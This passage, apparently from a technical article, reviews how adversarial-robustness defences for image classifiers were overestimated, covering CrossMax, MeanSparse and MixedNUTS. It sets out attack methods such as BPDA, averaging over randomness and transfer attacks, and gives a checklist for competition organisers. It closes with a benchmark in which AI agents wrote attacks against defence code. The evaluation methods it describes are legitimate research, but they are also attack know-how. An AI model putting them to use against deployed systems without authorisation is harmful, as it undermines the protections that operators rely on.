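|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
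| Compute the attack on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a similar attack based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average in the attacked copy made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. The adversarial examples computed on that copy also fooled the original model, so CrossMax had been hindering the attack's search for them. The test used only 100 images per dataset, so the final figures have a sampling error of about six points, but the drop is many times larger.

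Two existing tests would have given a warning. A plot of the loss around an image showed sharp spikes, where a gradient search easily gets stuck. Zhang and colleagues also ran a unit test for attacks, which replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and then runs the attack. A sound attack should succeed every time, but the defence's original evaluation code succeeded only 60% of the time.

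The original version of the re-evaluation wrongly reported near-zero robustness. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025), who had co-developed the defence, traced this to a bug in the attack. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the change reached about 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after 20. Zhang and colleagues accepted the correction and published the figures shown in the table.

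Fort maintains that the defence has some real robustness. He measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack, using a stronger version than the one that scored 13.6%. The stronger version uses all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. Its accuracy is still far below the robustness implied by the AutoAttack results.

He also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the network, because they change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and most of them chose the same wrong class as the network. Two images are too few to show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own perturbations resembled the new class and others did not.

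The disagreement matters because the paper introducing the defence had presented recognisable perturbations as a sign of robustness. Taking gradient steps from a plain grey image towards a class produced a picture of that class. Robust networks often behave this way, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a network that does so need not be robust. An earlier defence, ME-Net, had similarly interpretable gradients but little robustness.

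### Smaller errors at the top of the leaderboard

Errors of two or three points are harder to spot and can still decide a ranking. Wherever MeanSparse replaces a small deviation in a network's features with the average, its slope is zero, so it blocks part of the gradient. RobustBench now lists results for two CIFAR-10 entries under APGD with BPDA, and its CIFAR-100 leaderboard has one more:

| Dataset and base network | Base network, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA |
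|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, a gain of one to two points became a loss. MeanSparse's leading ImageNet entry scored 62.12%, while *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) gives 59.56% for the unmodified Swin-L. This difference of 2.6 points is about the size of the gains lost on CIFAR, so it should not count as added robustness until the entry has withstood the same attack.

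Another CIFAR-10 entry, which adds a neural differential equation to an adversarially trained network, shows how much a robustness score depends on the attack. Pei and colleagues measured 92.4% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, and accuracy fell by only about two points between 2/255 and 10/255. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 71.28%. Adding adversarial examples computed on the underlying network lowered this to 64.20%, below that network's own 66.56%.

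### Mixtures of a robust and an ordinary network

MixedNUTS has a different weakness. Its AutoAttack scores apply to a white-box attacker, and the ranking changes when the attacker cannot see the classifier. The scores themselves seem sound, since the paper's own adaptive attack lowered them by only 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 on CIFAR-100.

Djilani and colleagues ran 14 black-box attacks on nine robust ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images and perturbations of up to 4/255. The MixedNUTS mixture of Swin-L and ConvNeXt V2-L ranked second under AutoAttack. But against seven of the 14 attacks, it did worse than the plain adversarially trained ResNets by Salman and others, which score 20 to 33 points lower under AutoAttack. Djilani and colleagues suspect the cause is the network in the mixture that was not adversarially trained, because attackers usually compute transfer attacks on such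 networks, and the attacks carry over best to similar ones.

This seems a likely explanation, though they did not test it by changing the ordinary member. The practical effect is also limited. These seven attacks fooled the plain ResNets on at most about 3% of images, so an entry can do worse than the ResNets and still withstand most transfer attacks. But such an entry could lose several places in a contest like the one in 2017, where attackers had no access to the defences.

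The choice of source network matters when using transfer attacks to check for masking. Djilani and colleagues found that the GHOST attack succeeded on 0.5% of images against Swin-L when computed on an ordinary network, and on 8.2% when computed on a robust one. For BASES, which combines several source networks with queries, the same change raised success from 1.3% to 12.6%. A transfer test that uses only ordinary networks can therefore miss most of the weaknesses it is meant to find.

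### Checks for an organiser

Organisers can run most of the following checks with standard software on about 1,000 images:

1. **Plot accuracy against the radius, up to 255/255.** It should fall steadily and reach the level of guessing or lower. If it levels off above that, the attack has failed.
2. **Compare attacks of different strength.** PGD should beat FGSM, and both PGD and targeted APGD should beat Square. More steps should never raise accuracy.
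3. **Remove each added part in turn.** Compute the attack on the copy without the filter, special layer or voting rule, then submit the images to the full entry. If they do more damage than a direct attack, the part was masking gradients.
4. **Use BPDA on any part that returns roughly what it receives.** This takes about as long as ordinary PGD.
5. **Attack from other robust networks,** including the published network on which the entry builds.
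6. **Ban randomness, or average over it.** Zhang and colleagues found that their attack kept improving up to about 100 gradient samples per step, five times as many as AutoAttack uses.
7. **Check the attack itself.** A separate program should load the saved adversarial images, measure their distance from the originals and run the unmodified entry on them. This would have caught the bug that Fort found.

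The third and fourth checks are the most useful for competition entries, because teams often add parts to a known network. Either would have exposed the denoising front end, and the third exposed CrossMax. The checks can also indicate that a defence does not mask gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested filters that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One filter, Hyperprior, seemed robust, but its accuracy collapsed when the attack used substitute gradients. Another, which reconstructs more realistic images, lost little accuracy. Attacks using its true gradients were the strongest or a close second, as expected without masking, although at 16/255 a substitute sometimes did better.

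*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, concludes that no single evaluation procedure covers deterministic defences, random defences and newer kinds of system. It also cites work that found masking in TRADES under some settings. Organisers therefore need someone to study each leading entry and design an attack for it.

Language models may make that practical. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the paper and code for each defence and asked them to produce adversarial examples. The best agent succeeded on 21% of 51 real implementations. Another succeeded on 75% of 24 simplified ones but only 13% of the real ones, so messy research code was a large part of the difficulty. The agents used models from early 2025, and current agents should do considerably better. An organiser could run such an agent on the top ten entries before announcing a winner, and count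 only the adversarial images that pass the seventh check.
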